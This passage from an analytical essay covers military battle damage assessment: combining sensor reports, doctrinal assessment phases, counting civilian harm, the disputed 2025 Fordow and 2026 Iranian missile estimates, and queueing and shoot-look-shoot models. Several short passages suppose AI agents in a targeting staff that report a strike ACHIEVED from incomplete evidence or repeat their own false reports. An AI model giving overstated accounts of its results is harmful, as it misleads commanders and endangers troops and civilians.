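Requiring all three sensors to agree would reject almost half of the true reports. Requiring only two to agree would accept most of the true reports and still reject 97 percent of the false ones. This gain depends on the sensors being independent. If two of them share a video feed, their agreement can override the third sensor even though it rests on a single observation.

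Updating by odds works even when sensors disagree. After the agent's claim and one sensor's report of damage, confidence was 98 percent. If a second sensor of the same quality finds no damage, confidence falls to 90 percent. If a third then reports damage, confidence rises to almost 99 percent, so one contrary report cannot permanently block the claim.

A failed sensor should not count as evidence that a strike failed. Of the reports "the camera found no damage", "cloud hid the target" and "the camera was off", only the first is direct evidence that the strike failed. The 2011 missile-warning instruction requires regional sites to immediately report any outage that lasts, or is likely to last, more than two minutes, along with its cause and the expected time of repair. A strike log could include the same information for each sensor.

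Under the completion condition for the crossing, the helicopters still cannot cross if a report is missing. The gap may also be a clue if the enemy caused it. Jamming might protect a working radar or hide the wreck of one, so the staff should find out why the report is missing before they decide what its absence means.

A staff that wants a strike to have worked can also easily find a reason to dismiss the one sensor report that contradicts it. To guard against this, the staff can record each sensor's expected error rate before the mission and require evidence of a fault before excluding its report. For example, a failed receiver test at 03:45 would be a good reason to exclude that receiver's report, while a claim that it must have detected something else would need to be investigated first.

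A single report can be enough to act on if one kind of error would be much worse than the other. According to Hayes, US regional commanders accept more false warnings of short-range missiles, which arrive within minutes, in exchange for faster warnings. Troops may die if they wait for a second sensor, while a false warning only makes them lose some time taking cover. The same reasoning supports letting a single detected signal halt the helicopter crossing, even though the signal may come from a decoy.

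## From physical damage to lost function to system-wide effect

After the attack on the radar in the valley, a staff could be 98 percent sure the rockets broke the antenna mast and still not know whether the helicopters can fly home safely. The radar crew may fit a spare mast, or a second radar may cover the same route. US doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three phases, which cover the physical damage, the target's function and the wider system the target belongs to.

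| | Question | Usual evidence | Who usually produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase 1** | Did the weapon hit, and what physical damage or change did it cause? | Mission report, weapon video, first drone or satellite images | Intelligence staff close to the attacking unit |
| **Phase 2** | How much of its function has the target lost, and for how long? | Phase 1 results, intercepted signals, later images, reports from the ground | Intelligence staff at the joint headquarters, with help from national agencies |
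| **Phase 3** | What can the whole target system still do? | Phase 2 results for many targets, and signs of how the enemy has adapted | Analysts at the regional command and specialists in national agencies |

A Phase 1 assessment can be ready within hours because it often needs only one good source. In the valley it might read "antenna mast snapped, CONFIRMED".

Phase 2 takes longer because camera images often don't show whether the target still works. Analysts add other intelligence to the Phase 1 result, and they need to know how the target worked before the attack. For the radar, they might check whether the listening post still detects a signal and whether the crew has a spare mast.

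In Phase 3, the system is everything that could find or hit a helicopter in the valley, including other radars, lookouts and missile teams. The enemy will also react to the attack, perhaps by moving a radar in from another sector. Analysts may need days or weeks to see what the system can still do.

Later evidence can also overturn an assessment made in an earlier phase. If the listening post picks up the radar's signal an hour after analysts recorded the snapped mast, the analysts have to change the functional estimate at once. They should also look at the image again, because it may show a decoy. They should keep both assessments in the log with their times, since someone may already have acted on the first.

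An agent that reports "radar destroyed" after receiving only an acknowledgement has no evidence for any of the three phases. If it later receives a sharp image of a broken mast, it has good evidence of physical damage (Phase 1), but the image alone doesn't support "the route is safe", which is a claim about the system-wide effect (Phase 3).

### Lost function, recovery time and the task

The Joint Chiefs' instruction on combat assessment grades functional damage as none, light, moderate, or severe. The grade can differ widely from the physical damage. A bomb may bring down the roof of a command post while the staff keep working in the basement, and a small fragment may cut the one cable that connects a radar to its missile launchers.

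Analysts also estimate a minimum and a maximum recovery time. For the radar, with a spare mast already on a lorry, the minimum might be two hours, if the crew are trained and the spare fits, and the maximum might be two days, if they have to send for parts.

The figure that matters depends on the decision. The helicopter crews should plan around two hours, and the listening post needs to be back on watch before then. If an attack has damaged a power line that also feeds a hospital, whoever arranges fuel for the hospital's generators should plan for the maximum. If an agent reports only "out of action", neither the crews nor the people arranging fuel have the figure they need.

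The assessors then compare the result with the task and record a verdict of ACHIEVED, NOT ACHIEVED or UNKNOWN. The verdict can differ from what the damage alone would suggest. Masterson's B-52 crews hit no vehicles, but the Iraqi force retreated after the attack. If the task was to keep that force from engaging, the verdict would have been ACHIEVED. In the valley, a wrecked radar would meet the task "destroy the radar" but not the task "keep every radar from tracking the helicopters" if a second one were still transmitting.

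The helicopters should not cross if the result is either UNKNOWN or NOT ACHIEVED. The staff might recommend another strike after NOT ACHIEVED, but they would normally try to get another look first if the result is UNKNOWN. An agent whose status field accepts only "success" or "fail" cannot record which of the two it was.

### The generator example

The doctrine uses a building that runs on a generator to show how physical damage relates to lost function. If the generator is the building's only source of power, its confirmed destruction means the building has lost power. If the building also has two backup generators at unknown locations, the same destruction counts as only light functional damage.

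The wreck looks the same in both cases, so a second photograph would not help. The analysts' knowledge of the building makes the difference. If nobody had discovered the backups before the attack, the analysts would have wrongly reported a total loss of power, even with a perfect image.

Suppose, for illustration, that either backup can carry the whole load and each starts 90 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the building almost certainly still has power. If they share a fuel tank and the attack has ruptured it, both will stop and the building will lose power, although nobody has found either backup.

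As with the power station, later signs such as lit windows can support the estimate of light functional damage, while others such as radio silence can lead analysts to raise it to severe. The recovery time changes too. The minimum is very short if the building's backups start in 30 seconds, but a building that has to wait for a new generator may be without power for weeks.

An AI agent with the task "cut power to the building" could easily stop too early. It might request a strike on the generator, receive an image of the wreck and report ACHIEVED. Its report about the generator would be accurate, but the building could still have power from another source. To prevent this, the staff could require the agent to list the building's known power sources and to report UNKNOWN if it cannot account for all of them.

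### From single targets to a system

Phase 3 results require more than a count of damaged targets. Suppose three radars cover the valley, and the staff are 95 percent sure that each one is out of action. If the three estimates are independent, the staff can be only about 86 percent sure that all three are out (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With ten radars, the figure falls to about 60 percent.

If the estimates could all be wrong for the same reason, the chance that all three radars are out of action could stay close to 95 percent. But if the estimates are wrong, all three radars may be working. This would happen if the staff judged each radar to be out of action because it was silent, when the enemy had ordered every crew to stop transmitting.

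In a system that needs all its parts, by contrast, staff can be fairly sure that the system has stopped even when they are unsure about each strike. For example, a fuel pipeline may depend on three pumping stations in a row. If the staff are only 60 percent sure that each station has stopped, they can still be about 94 percent sure that at least one has (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and one is enough to stop the fuel.

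Destroying 90 percent of targets can be a success or a failure. If the remaining 10 percent is a radar that covers a whole valley, helicopters flying through it are no safer than before. An AI agent that measures progress by adding up completion reports would miss this, even if every report were accurate. It would need a description of how the targets depend on one another, and someone would have to update that description as the enemy adapts.

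### Assessing harm to civilians

In collateral damage assessment, analysts compare the harm planners expected outside the target with the harm that occurred, to see whether the next estimate needs to change. They often start with the same images and video they use to assess the target, so their work has the same gaps that Lewis and colleagues found in assessments made from the air.

In September 2024 the Joint Chiefs supplemented the instruction with an interim notice on civilian harm. The notice relies on a December 2023 Pentagon policy that defines civilian harm as civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects. Where practicable, the policy also includes wider effects on the services and systems that civilians depend on. This brings collateral damage closer to the three phases. For example, if the clinic next door drew power from the generator, a strike on the generator harms the clinic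 even if the building is undamaged.

The standard of proof is lower for civilian casualties than for damage to a target. In its report to Congress on civilian casualties in 2024, the Department of Defense counted casualties when it was "more likely than not" that at least one had occurred. That means a likelihood above 50 percent, while CONFIRMED requires at least 95 percent. A 70 percent likelihood would therefore be enough to report a civilian death but not to confirm that a radar was destroyed. The lower threshold makes sense because a high one would leave out many real deaths.

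The count can understate or overstate how many strikes harmed civilians. If each of ten strikes had a 40 percent chance of having harmed a civilian, about four probably did, but none would pass the threshold to be counted. At 60 percent each, all ten would be counted, although only about six probably harmed anyone. Staff could avoid both errors by recording the percentages and adding them up.

The report also has a rule about responsibility that could apply to strikes involving AI. The department counts civilian casualties caused by a munition from a US aircraft, even when a multinational staff planned the strike and a foreign controller guided it. On the same principle, casualties would count whether an officer or an AI agent proposed the target.

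The organisation behind these assessments has shrunk. DoW Inspector General (2026), a May 2026 audit of the department's civilian-harm programme, found hiring delays, missed deadlines and inadequate guidance from the steering committee. Two senior officials had proposed major changes in February 2025. The Secretary of War had not announced a decision, but parts of the department had already ended funding for the programme's data platform, stopped holding committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many staff. The inspector general concluded that the department may not be complying with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have.

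Department of War (2026), the annual report of the department's centre for civilian protection, gives a similar account. By the end of September 2025, the combatant commands had reorganised, reduced or ended their civilian-harm work, though some kept part of their staff and activities. The report still lists the 2023 policy and a July 2024 Joint Chiefs' instruction on civilian harm as current guidance. The rules therefore remain, but many of the people who would apply them have left. An AI agent might take over some of the paperwork, but it could not replace an investigator who visits a village.

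No public replacement is known for either the combat assessment instruction or the interim notice. The Joint Targeting School was still teaching the instruction's method in August 2026, but its syllabus gives the instruction's number without the letter that identifies the edition, so a minor revision would not show there. Whether the notice is still in force is less certain, because an interim notice can lapse without being replaced.

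### Fordow in June 2025

The US attack on Iran's nuclear sites shows how assessments can conflict when people answer questions from different phases. On 22 June 2025, seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 of the largest US bunker-penetrating bombs. Twelve hit Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, and two hit a plant at Natanz. A submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, near Isfahan.

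| Date (2025) | Source | Judgment | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June, US time | President Trump | Enrichment sites "completely and totally obliterated" | None given |
| 22 June | General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Extremely severe damage at all three sites | Initial, with a final assessment to follow |
| 24 June | Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked assessment | Nuclear programme set back by months | Low |
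| 25 June | John Ratcliffe, CIA director | Programme severely damaged, key sites would take years to rebuild | None given, but cited "credible intelligence" |
| 2 July | Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell | Programme set back by one to two years | None given |
| 17 July | US officials, cited by NBC News | Fordow mostly destroyed, the other two sites less badly damaged | None given |

There was strong evidence that the weapons had worked. Caine said on 26 June that the bombers had aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts, and that the bombs had guided to their aimpoints and exploded as designed. Satellite images showed fresh holes in the ridge above the plant. Caine told reporters that "we don't grade our own homework" and left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies.

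But nobody outside Iran could see the underground halls. To judge the damage there, analysts had to combine the evidence about the bombs with years of tests and computer models of how such bombs affect buried structures. In military doctrine, an estimated damage assessment (EDA) is a damage estimate based on mission reports and known weapon performance, made without adequate intelligence from after the strike. An EDA can be good, but it depends on the model. If the rock was harder than expected or Iran had added a blast barrier, every bomb could have worked perfectly and still done less damage than the model predicted.

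Fordow could have lost its function even if its halls had not collapsed. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning at very high speed, and strong vibration can wreck them. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, judged within days that the plant's centrifuges were no longer working. His judgment was a reasonable inference from how the machines work, but no inspector had seen them.

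How far the attack set back Iran's whole programme depended on more than the loss of Fordow. Before the attack, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, by the IAEA's estimate. It also had skilled staff and possibly spare centrifuges elsewhere. If Iran had moved the uranium in time or could dig it out, it might need only months to resume some enrichment at another site. Grossi thought Fordow had stopped working, but he also said Iran could have some centrifuges running again in "a matter of months".

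Some of the estimates in the table are compatible because they concern different phases. Ratcliffe's "years" referred to rebuilding particular facilities, which is a Phase 2 recovery time. The Defense Intelligence Agency's "months" referred to the programme, which belongs to Phase 3, so both could be right. But Parnell's estimate of one to two years also concerned the programme, so it conflicts with the agency's. Later intelligence may explain the change, but the Pentagon did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to tell.

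Officials cited the agency's low confidence as a reason to dismiss its estimate. Low confidence means that the evidence is thin or fragmentary, so the true setback could have been longer or shorter than the months it estimated. Unlike the label POSSIBLE, it does not give a probability. Low confidence in the estimate also did not make "obliterated" more likely to be true. The agency called its work preliminary and said that it had been unable to examine the sites, which would give the best indication.

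Inspections would have shown the state of the halls, how many centrifuges still worked and where the uranium was. But Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, and by November 2025 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Later official estimates therefore did not necessarily rest on much better evidence. An AI agent that ranked reports by date or by the speaker's seniority would not have identified the most reliable one.

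### Counting Iran's missiles in 2026

A second dispute, over how much of Iran's missile force remained, followed the US and Israeli strikes in the war that began in February 2026. In June, President Trump said that 21 to 22 percent of Iran's missiles remained. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, US officials told The Wall Street Journal in November that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, and even the lower number was over half of the pre-war stock.

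Many outlets repeated the estimate. Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* (2026) noted that it appeared to contradict the administration's earlier claims about the damage. In Israel, ynet's *The intelligence estimate that contradicts the declarations of "destruction"* (2026, in Hebrew) contrasted it with Prime Minister Netanyahu's statements about crushing the missile programme. These articles all rest on the same officials' account, so they count as one source.

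Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports that the officials had low confidence in the estimate because it is hard to track how many missiles Iran has in storage or ready to launch. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". The pre-war figure, on which every percentage depends, was also uncertain.

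Part of the gap between the June and November counts could come from what each one includes. A missile that Iran can no longer use may be in one of several conditions.

| Condition | What analysts might see | What happens to the count |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | Wreckage in the open, or very little if the missile was in a tunnel | The missile is gone for good |
| Buried | A collapsed tunnel entrance, then excavators | It drops out of a count of usable missiles and returns once Iran digs it out |
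| Damaged, then repaired | A damaged missile or launcher, then normal activity | It returns without any new production |
| Destroyed, then replaced | A factory at work again | A new missile raises the total, although the strike did destroy the old one |

The effect of burying missiles in a tunnel is especially easy to misread. A satellite image can confirm that a bomb has closed the tunnel, which is a Phase 1 result. But the missiles inside may be intact, in which case the loss of function lasts only until Iran clears the entrance. Recovery time is therefore a better measure of the strike's effect than physical damage. If Iran has bulldozers nearby, the minimum recovery time might be a few days.

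Iran launched some of its missiles during the war, so the share remaining does not measure how many the strikes destroyed. It also does not measure how many Iran can fire at once, which depends on launchers and crews as well.

New production can account for some of the increase. APA's *Iran producing 50 ballistic missiles a month despite US strikes* (2026) cites a Western intelligence assessment, obtained by Bloomberg, that puts output at about 50 missiles a month, roughly half of pre-war capacity. The Jerusalem Post describes the same figure as Iran's production capacity, so actual output may be lower.

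In the November report, 1,500 was at least half of the pre-war stock, which implies a stock of no more than about 3,000. The calculation below uses that maximum, the higher of the president's percentages, the lowest November estimate and the longest possible gap between the dates. Each choice makes it easier to attribute the difference to production.

| Step | Missiles |
|---|---|
| Largest pre-war stock that fits the November report | 3,000 |
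| 22 percent of that stock, remaining in June | 660 |
| Built from 1 June to 14 November, at 50 a month | 275 |
| Expected stock in November | 935 |
| Lowest November estimate | 1,500 |
| Missiles still unexplained | 565 |

Even on these assumptions, production accounts for only about a third of the increase. For production to account for all of it, Iran would have had to build around 150 missiles a month, three times the reported rate and well above its pre-war capacity. At the top of the November range, the number of unexplained missiles rises to 1,565.

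By the same figures, if Iran had 1,500 missiles in November and production was the only change since June, it had about 1,225 in June. That is 41 percent of a pre-war stock of 3,000, and almost twice the president's figure. If Iran fired any missiles between June and November, it must have had even more in June.

Something else must explain the rest of the gap. Iran may have dug out or repaired several hundred missiles, or imported some. The June figure may have covered only missiles that Iran could launch at the time, or only certain types. Analysts may also have counted decoys as real missiles, or underestimated how many Iran had hidden. Or the November estimate may be too high. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* reported a few days earlier that Iran probably had at least 1,700 ballistic missiles left. That figure fits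 the November range, but it may draw on much of the same intelligence.

Without the calculation behind the president's percentage, nobody outside the government can say which explanation matters most. i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) reports that Iran is rebuilding despite damage to its production sites, but the reported pace is too slow to have brought its stock back to half the former level since the June claim. This rules out the simplest defence of that claim, that it was correct when made and Iran has since rebuilt.

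The officials had little confidence in the missile count, but they considered it clear that Iran could still launch substantial attacks. A force with 1,500 missiles and one with 2,500 can both do great damage, so the Phase 3 judgment holds across the whole range. That judgment may also be more useful to a commander than the count. Officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran's recovery had affected the president's thinking about whether to strike again.

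If AI agents keep the running totals in a future campaign, they could quickly repeat the June problem. One agent might turn "tunnel entrance collapsed" into "missile base destroyed", and another might subtract every missile at that base from the enemy's stock. To avoid this, the log could have separate totals for missiles that someone has seen destroyed, missiles that are probably buried and missiles with no recent information. When excavators appear at the tunnel, the staff can revise the number of buried missiles without working out what "destroyed" meant.

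## What waiting for confirmation costs

While a staff waits for better evidence about one strike, the next strikes are already under way. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), written by a former US Navy intelligence officer, cites a Washington Post report that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. At that pace, a new target needs a damage assessment every 86 seconds. The article also notes that armed forces have far more information to process when they can see farther and hit faster.

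Confirmation latency is the time from a completion report to a judgment that meets the required level of confidence. If the wait is long, helicopters may miss their crossing time, or a crew may drive a damaged radar away for repair. Staff can shorten the wait by accepting weaker evidence, but they may then send the helicopters past a working radar.

### The parts of the wait

A sensor has to reach the target, and its data have to reach an analyst, who interprets them. Someone then reviews the result, and the headquarters releases it to the people who need it. Few records show how long each step takes. *Assessing Airpower's Effects* (Rauch, 2002), a US Air Force officer's history of damage assessment, gives some figures. Others come from a Korean exercise described in *Battle Damage Assessment: The Ground Truth* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005).

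| Part | Documented time | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor arrival | 5 to 7 minutes after the strike, to let smoke clear | Reconnaissance aircraft in Vietnam |
| Transmission | A 24-hour backlog of mission reports | Korean exercise, 2002 |
| Analysis | Within 2 hours of the aircraft landing, including sending the report | Reconnaissance bases in the Second World War |
| Review | No separate figure, but agencies had to settle disagreements before Washington released new targets | Vietnam |
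| Release | Up to 4 hours to post a product on the command's website | Korean exercise, 2002 |

The rows come from different settings, so their sum would not be a typical total. But they suggest that even if a sensor arrives within minutes, the answer can still take most of a day.

In Europe during the Second World War, planners at first waited up to a day for an initial assessment and at least 48 hours for a final one. The Allies then moved some photo interpreters to the reconnaissance bases, where they usually sent out a first report within two hours of the aircraft landing. A harder delay to remove was the wait for accurate photographs of bomb damage, which one leading British interpreter said often took several weeks to obtain because the enemy first had to knock down the ruins and clear the debris.

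In Vietnam, about 12 hours typically passed between photographing an anti-aircraft missile site and distributing the damage report. The enemy could move such a site in four hours, so even an accurate report might describe a place the missiles had already left. Cameras on the attacking aircraft gave coarser pictures within a few hours of landing. Commanders valued these pictures partly because Washington sometimes withdrew permission to attack a target after a limited period, even if it was still standing.

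In the 1991 Gulf War, cockpit video could be available four hours after landing, while units in the field often waited several days for assessments from the national imagery centre. Only four of the 12 systems that distributed images in the theatre could pass them to another system. Rauch describes a suspected underground nuclear facility that went six days without an adequate assessment, and the war ended before anyone could recommend a second attack on it.

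A drone can now send live video, which removes most of the first two delays for targets it can see. The other three delays still depend largely on how a headquarters organises its work.

### The joint test of 2000 to 2004

In August 2000, the Pentagon set up an Army-led programme to find out why damage assessment was so slow and how to improve it. The programme ended in September 2004. Diehl directed the test, and Sloan was a military analyst at Computer Sciences Corporation.

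The team first modelled the existing procedures, then measured how they worked in Ulchi Focus Lens 2002, a large exercise in South Korea. It tested improved procedures in the 2003 exercise. Observers sat in the main headquarters while software captured planning documents and messages. The team also collected data and interviewed staff during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Many of the delays came from problems with software and data, and had little to do with sensors. The 24-hour backlog arose because the simulation and the players' databases used different versions of a standard message format. Staff assessing damage at the air operations centre were not using the software that showed last-minute target changes, so they could have sent a sensor to inspect a target that nobody had attacked. Results were scattered across several unconnected systems, so anyone who wanted the overall picture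 had to search for them.

The team also found reasons to doubt the assessments. Analysts relied almost entirely on images, although the simulation could produce reports from more than 50 other collection assets. Many of the people sent to help had no training in damage assessment.

Some of the remedies were simple. The team built a website that drew results from three separate systems, and it replaced a manual process so that special forces could report strikes almost immediately. An Air Force Reserve squadron began supplying trained staff for the exercises. Nineteen improvements became permanent, according to the Pentagon test office's summary, *Joint Battle Damage Assessment (JBDA)*.

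Neither account gives the number of hours saved or the share of assessments that were correct before and after the changes. The test is therefore good evidence about what caused the delays but weak evidence about how much the remedies helped. A headquarters testing AI agents could avoid this gap by recording when each person or system receives and passes on a report, and whether the final judgment was correct.

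### Iraq in 2003

US ground forces reached Baghdad about three weeks after the invasion began. An assessment that took several days could easily arrive after American troops had fought the Iraqi unit it covered or driven past it. Diehl and Sloan write that operations moved too fast for damage assessment to keep up in both Afghanistan and Iraq, as they had in 1991. Mission reports came in several formats, and untrained staff arrived to do the work, even though earlier wars had exposed the same problem.

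Commanders increasingly acted on predicted damage from precision weapons instead of waiting for a formal report. This is close to what doctrine calls an estimated damage assessment. Supporters argued that the weapons were growing more accurate and that sensors were too scarce to use on targets already struck when they could be finding new ones. Critics replied that a prediction does not establish whether the target still functions or whether the strike met its objective.

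Whether to wait for confirmation or act on the prediction depends on what the commander needs to know. Suppose a weapon destroys its target 90 percent of the time. If 100 of these weapons each attack a different vehicle in an armoured division, the commander can expect about ten of those vehicles to survive and can plan for that without knowing which ones. But a helicopter crew that has to fly past a particular radar needs to know whether that radar was destroyed. If they rely on the prediction, they have a one in ten chance of flying past it while it still works.

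Diehl and Sloan helped run the programme and had an interest in showing that its remedies were needed. GAO's *Military Operations* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, also called for action on continuing problems with damage assessment and recommended a plan to supply enough trained staff when combat began. But the test team had given the auditors information, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

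### How a backlog builds

The number of strikes awaiting confirmation equals the rate of new strikes multiplied by the average wait. Striking a thousand targets in 24 hours means about 42 strikes an hour. If each confirmation takes six hours, about 250 strikes are unconfirmed at any moment, even if the analysts keep up.

If the analysts cannot keep up, the wait grows. At 30 reports cleared an hour, for example, the queue would grow by almost 12 an hour and reach 280 after a day. A report that arrived at that point would wait more than nine hours before anyone looked at it. After four days at the same pace, the queue would hold 1,120 reports and the wait would be about 37 hours.

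Strikes in Iran seem to have slowed after the first day. The Pentagon's sworn declaration described earlier gave just over 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If that figure and the first-day figure count the same kind of strike, the next three days averaged about 14 targets an hour. Analysts assessing 30 an hour would have cleared the first day's backlog in roughly 17 hours. Assessment would therefore have been hardest on the opening day and the night after it, when a commander is also likely to be making many of the largest decisions.

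Even analysts who can keep up on average will sometimes have a queue, because strikes arrive in bursts. Gaver and Jacobs (2002), in *Battlespace / Information War (BAT/IW)*, apply this principle to sensors, communications and weapons. The simplest formula treats all the analysts as one team and assumes that strikes arrive at random and take varying times to check:

average time in hours = 1 / (reports cleared per hour − reports arriving per hour)

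If 41.7 reports arrive each hour and the team can clear 43 an hour, a report will take 45 minutes on average to clear in the long run. If the team can clear 50 an hour, the average falls to seven minutes. A staff with just enough analysts will therefore have much longer waits than one with some to spare.

Analysts can also speed up by spending less time on each report. Five people who spend ten minutes per report clear 30 an hour, and at seven minutes they clear almost 43. The backlog stops growing, but they may no longer have time to open a second image or ask where a report came from. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval provides little control when an analyst signs off reports only to shorten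 the queue.

Changing the order in which analysts assess strikes is safer. If 100 of the day's 1,000 strikes each affect another decision, analysts can assess those first, at about four an hour, and leave the rest for later. In the Korean exercise, Diehl and Sloan found too little emphasis on high-interest targets. But a strike that matters little to the next operation may have killed civilians, so analysts should also consider possible civilian harm when they set the order.

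### Shooting, looking and shooting again

Shoot-look-shoot is a standard mathematical model in military research for deciding when to check a target. Jacobs and Gaver (1997) explain in *Probability models for battle damage assessment (simple shoot-look-shoot and beyond)* that the model uses damage assessment to decide whether another shot is necessary.

*Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) begins with a weapon that kills its target 90 percent of the time. Two shots give a 99 percent chance of a kill. If the crew check the target after the first shot and fire again only if it survived, the chance stays the same but the average number of shots falls from 2 to 1.1.

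Suppose each shot from a less accurate weapon has a 70 percent chance of a kill. Firing two shots without checking the result of the first raises the chance to 91 percent. If the crew could check perfectly and instantly after the first shot, they would need a second only 30 percent of the time, so they would have the same 91 percent chance while firing an average of 1.3 rounds instead of two.

Real looks are sometimes wrong, and the target may leave before the result arrives. With at most two shots, the general formulas are

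chance of a kill = *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*) × *p* × *s*

average rounds = 1 + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*) + *p* × *b*

Here *p* is the chance that a shot kills, *a* is the share of live targets that the look misclassifies as dead, *b* is the share of dead targets that it misclassifies as live, and *s* is the chance that a surviving target is still there for the second shot. The formulas assume that the crew fire at the old position if the target has moved and they don't know it.

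The table assumes throughout that the weapon has a 70 percent chance of killing its target. With the imperfect look, 10 percent of live targets are wrongly judged dead and 20 percent of dead targets are wrongly judged live. For the slow look, *s* is 61 percent, which is the value if targets leave at random after an average of four hours and the crew waits two hours.

| Tactic | Chance of a kill | Average rounds |
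|---|---|---|
| One shot | 70% | 1 |
| Two shots without looking | 91% | 2 |
| Perfect, instant look | 91% | 1.3 |
| Imperfect, instant look | 89% | 1.4 |
| Imperfect look after a two-hour wait | 81.5% | 1.4 |
| Look that is always wrong | 70% | 1.7 |

Errors in the look lower the result by only two percentage points and use an extra tenth of a round. Waiting for the look lowers the result by about seven more points, because many of the surviving targets have left. For a mobile target, an immediate look can therefore be better than a later, somewhat more accurate one.

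On these figures, skipping the look makes sense if the target is valuable enough. Compared with the slow look, firing two rounds at once uses 0.6 more rounds and raises the chance of a kill by 9.5 percentage points, which is worthwhile if destroying the target is worth more than about six rounds. If the imperfect look is instant, destroying the target must be worth more than about 28 rounds. Destroying a radar that threatens a helicopter full of soldiers could easily be worth that much in either case, but destroying an empty truck probably would not. The calculation leaves out civilians near the target, whom a second round would also endanger.

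In the last row of the table, the crew leave every surviving target alone and fire again at every dead one. They would do better to fire once and never check the damage. *Bomb damage assessment and sortie requirements* (1997) makes the same point about computer models of war, in which having no assessment is worse than perfect assessment but better than extremely bad assessment. An AI agent that repeats its own false reports could similarly leave a staff worse off than having no agent check targets.

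### Many targets and costly looks

Glazebrook and Washburn prove that a crew with several identical targets can expect the most kills by always firing at the one most likely to be alive. After each report, the crew use the reporter's known error rates to update the likelihood that a target is alive, much as the staff updated the odds for the radar. The rule works even when the reports are unreliable, provided the crew know how unreliable they are.

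Checking the damage after each shot can send the crew back and forth between targets, which takes time. *Evaluating the effectiveness of shoot–look–shoot tactics* (Aviv and Kress, 1998) compares several tactics for cases where damage information is incomplete and concludes that a simple one may be best for both efficient fire and convenience.

Looking may also occupy a drone that other troops need, or expose an observer. If a crew will keep firing until an always-accurate look shows the target is dead, they can look after every round or after every two. If each round has a 70 percent chance of killing the target, looking after every two is better when avoiding one look is worth firing more than about 2.3 extra rounds.

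A deadline also changes the best tactic. Glazebrook and Washburn describe defenders who must stop incoming missiles and have time for only a few salvos. In the early salvos, the defenders should hold some interceptors back to avoid wasting them on missiles they have already destroyed. In the last salvo, they should fire everything they have left, because they won't be able to fire again after checking which missiles remain.

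In *Internetting of Fires*, Olwell and Washburn (2002) estimated how much perfect, instant assessment could add to the target value destroyed in a simulated land battle. In one sample scenario, well-coordinated shooters destroyed 31 percent of the total target value without any assessment between shots. Perfect assessment could have raised that to at most 34 percent. In another scenario, it could have raised the share from 31 percent to at most 39 percent. They note that no real assessment system is this good, so the actual gain would be smaller.

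The gain can be much larger in a long campaign, because mistakes accumulate. Gaver and Jacobs modelled a 25-day invasion by 25,000 enemy units. A dead unit wrongly assessed as alive went back on the target list and used up a shooter's time and another weapon. The results below assume that the defenders also misidentified a target's type half the time.

| Time per shot | Damage assessments that are correct | Enemy units destroyed | Weapons fired | Weapons per unit destroyed |
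|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 14,200 | 52,300 | 3.7 |
| 1 hour | 100% | 21,200 | 39,200 | 1.9 |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 23,400 | 90,500 | 3.9 |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 24,800 | 47,000 | 1.9 |

Shooting twice as fast destroyed more enemy units than making every assessment correct. It also cut the defenders' own losses from about eight aircraft in 100 to between one and two, while perfect assessments cut them to about three. But it used more than twice as many weapons. A force with plenty of missiles might reasonably choose speed, while one running short would gain more from accurate assessment.

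These figures come from assumed inputs, and an assessment that is right only half the time is no better than chance. *Analytical Models for Battlespace Information Operations (BAT-IO)*, which presents an earlier model by the same researchers, Gaver and Jacobs, also found that strike effectiveness was very sensitive to assessment errors. Both models are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how many weapons a real campaign would use.

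### What it costs not to wait

The waste is easiest to calculate for munitions. If a force fires one weapon at each of 1,000 targets, and each weapon has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, about 300 targets survive. Without an assessment, the staff don't know which 300. They can leave the survivors in place, or fire another 1,000 rounds and waste about 700 on targets already destroyed. Some of those rounds may be hard to replace before the war ends.

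Rauch reports that poor damage assessment in the Gulf War led to needless second attacks, which put aircrews and their aircraft in danger. In a separate study of that war, GAO found that the failure to collect and share timely assessments had limited what air power could achieve.

The danger to troops is greatest when several strikes all have to work. Suppose four air defence sites cover a route, and each is hit with one shot that has a 70 percent chance of disabling it. If the results are independent, the chance that all four are disabled is only 24 percent. A commander who sends helicopters because of four "strike complete" entries will probably send them past at least one working site. By then, the helicopters may be too close to the sites for a second salvo.

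Waiting can also endanger troops. Soldiers under fire while the staff look for a second source may be safer if they move at once. A delay gives the enemy time to bring up a spare radar, as the crew in the valley were doing by 06:10. The staff can weigh these risks only if they know roughly how long confirmation will take, which is another reason to record the times in exercises.

Harm to civilians may stay hidden for longer, and even completed assessments tend to miss it. If nobody looks at all, injured people may wait longer for help.

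A delay also lets the same mistake happen again. Suppose a target list wrongly treats a type of building as military, and the first report of dead civilians takes six hours to reach the people who approve strikes. At the pace of the first day in Iran, forces would hit another 250 targets in that time. If one in 50 had the same error, about five of them would be civilian buildings. Pausing only the strikes that rely on the same data while analysts check the first results would prevent some of this harm without stopping the whole campaign.

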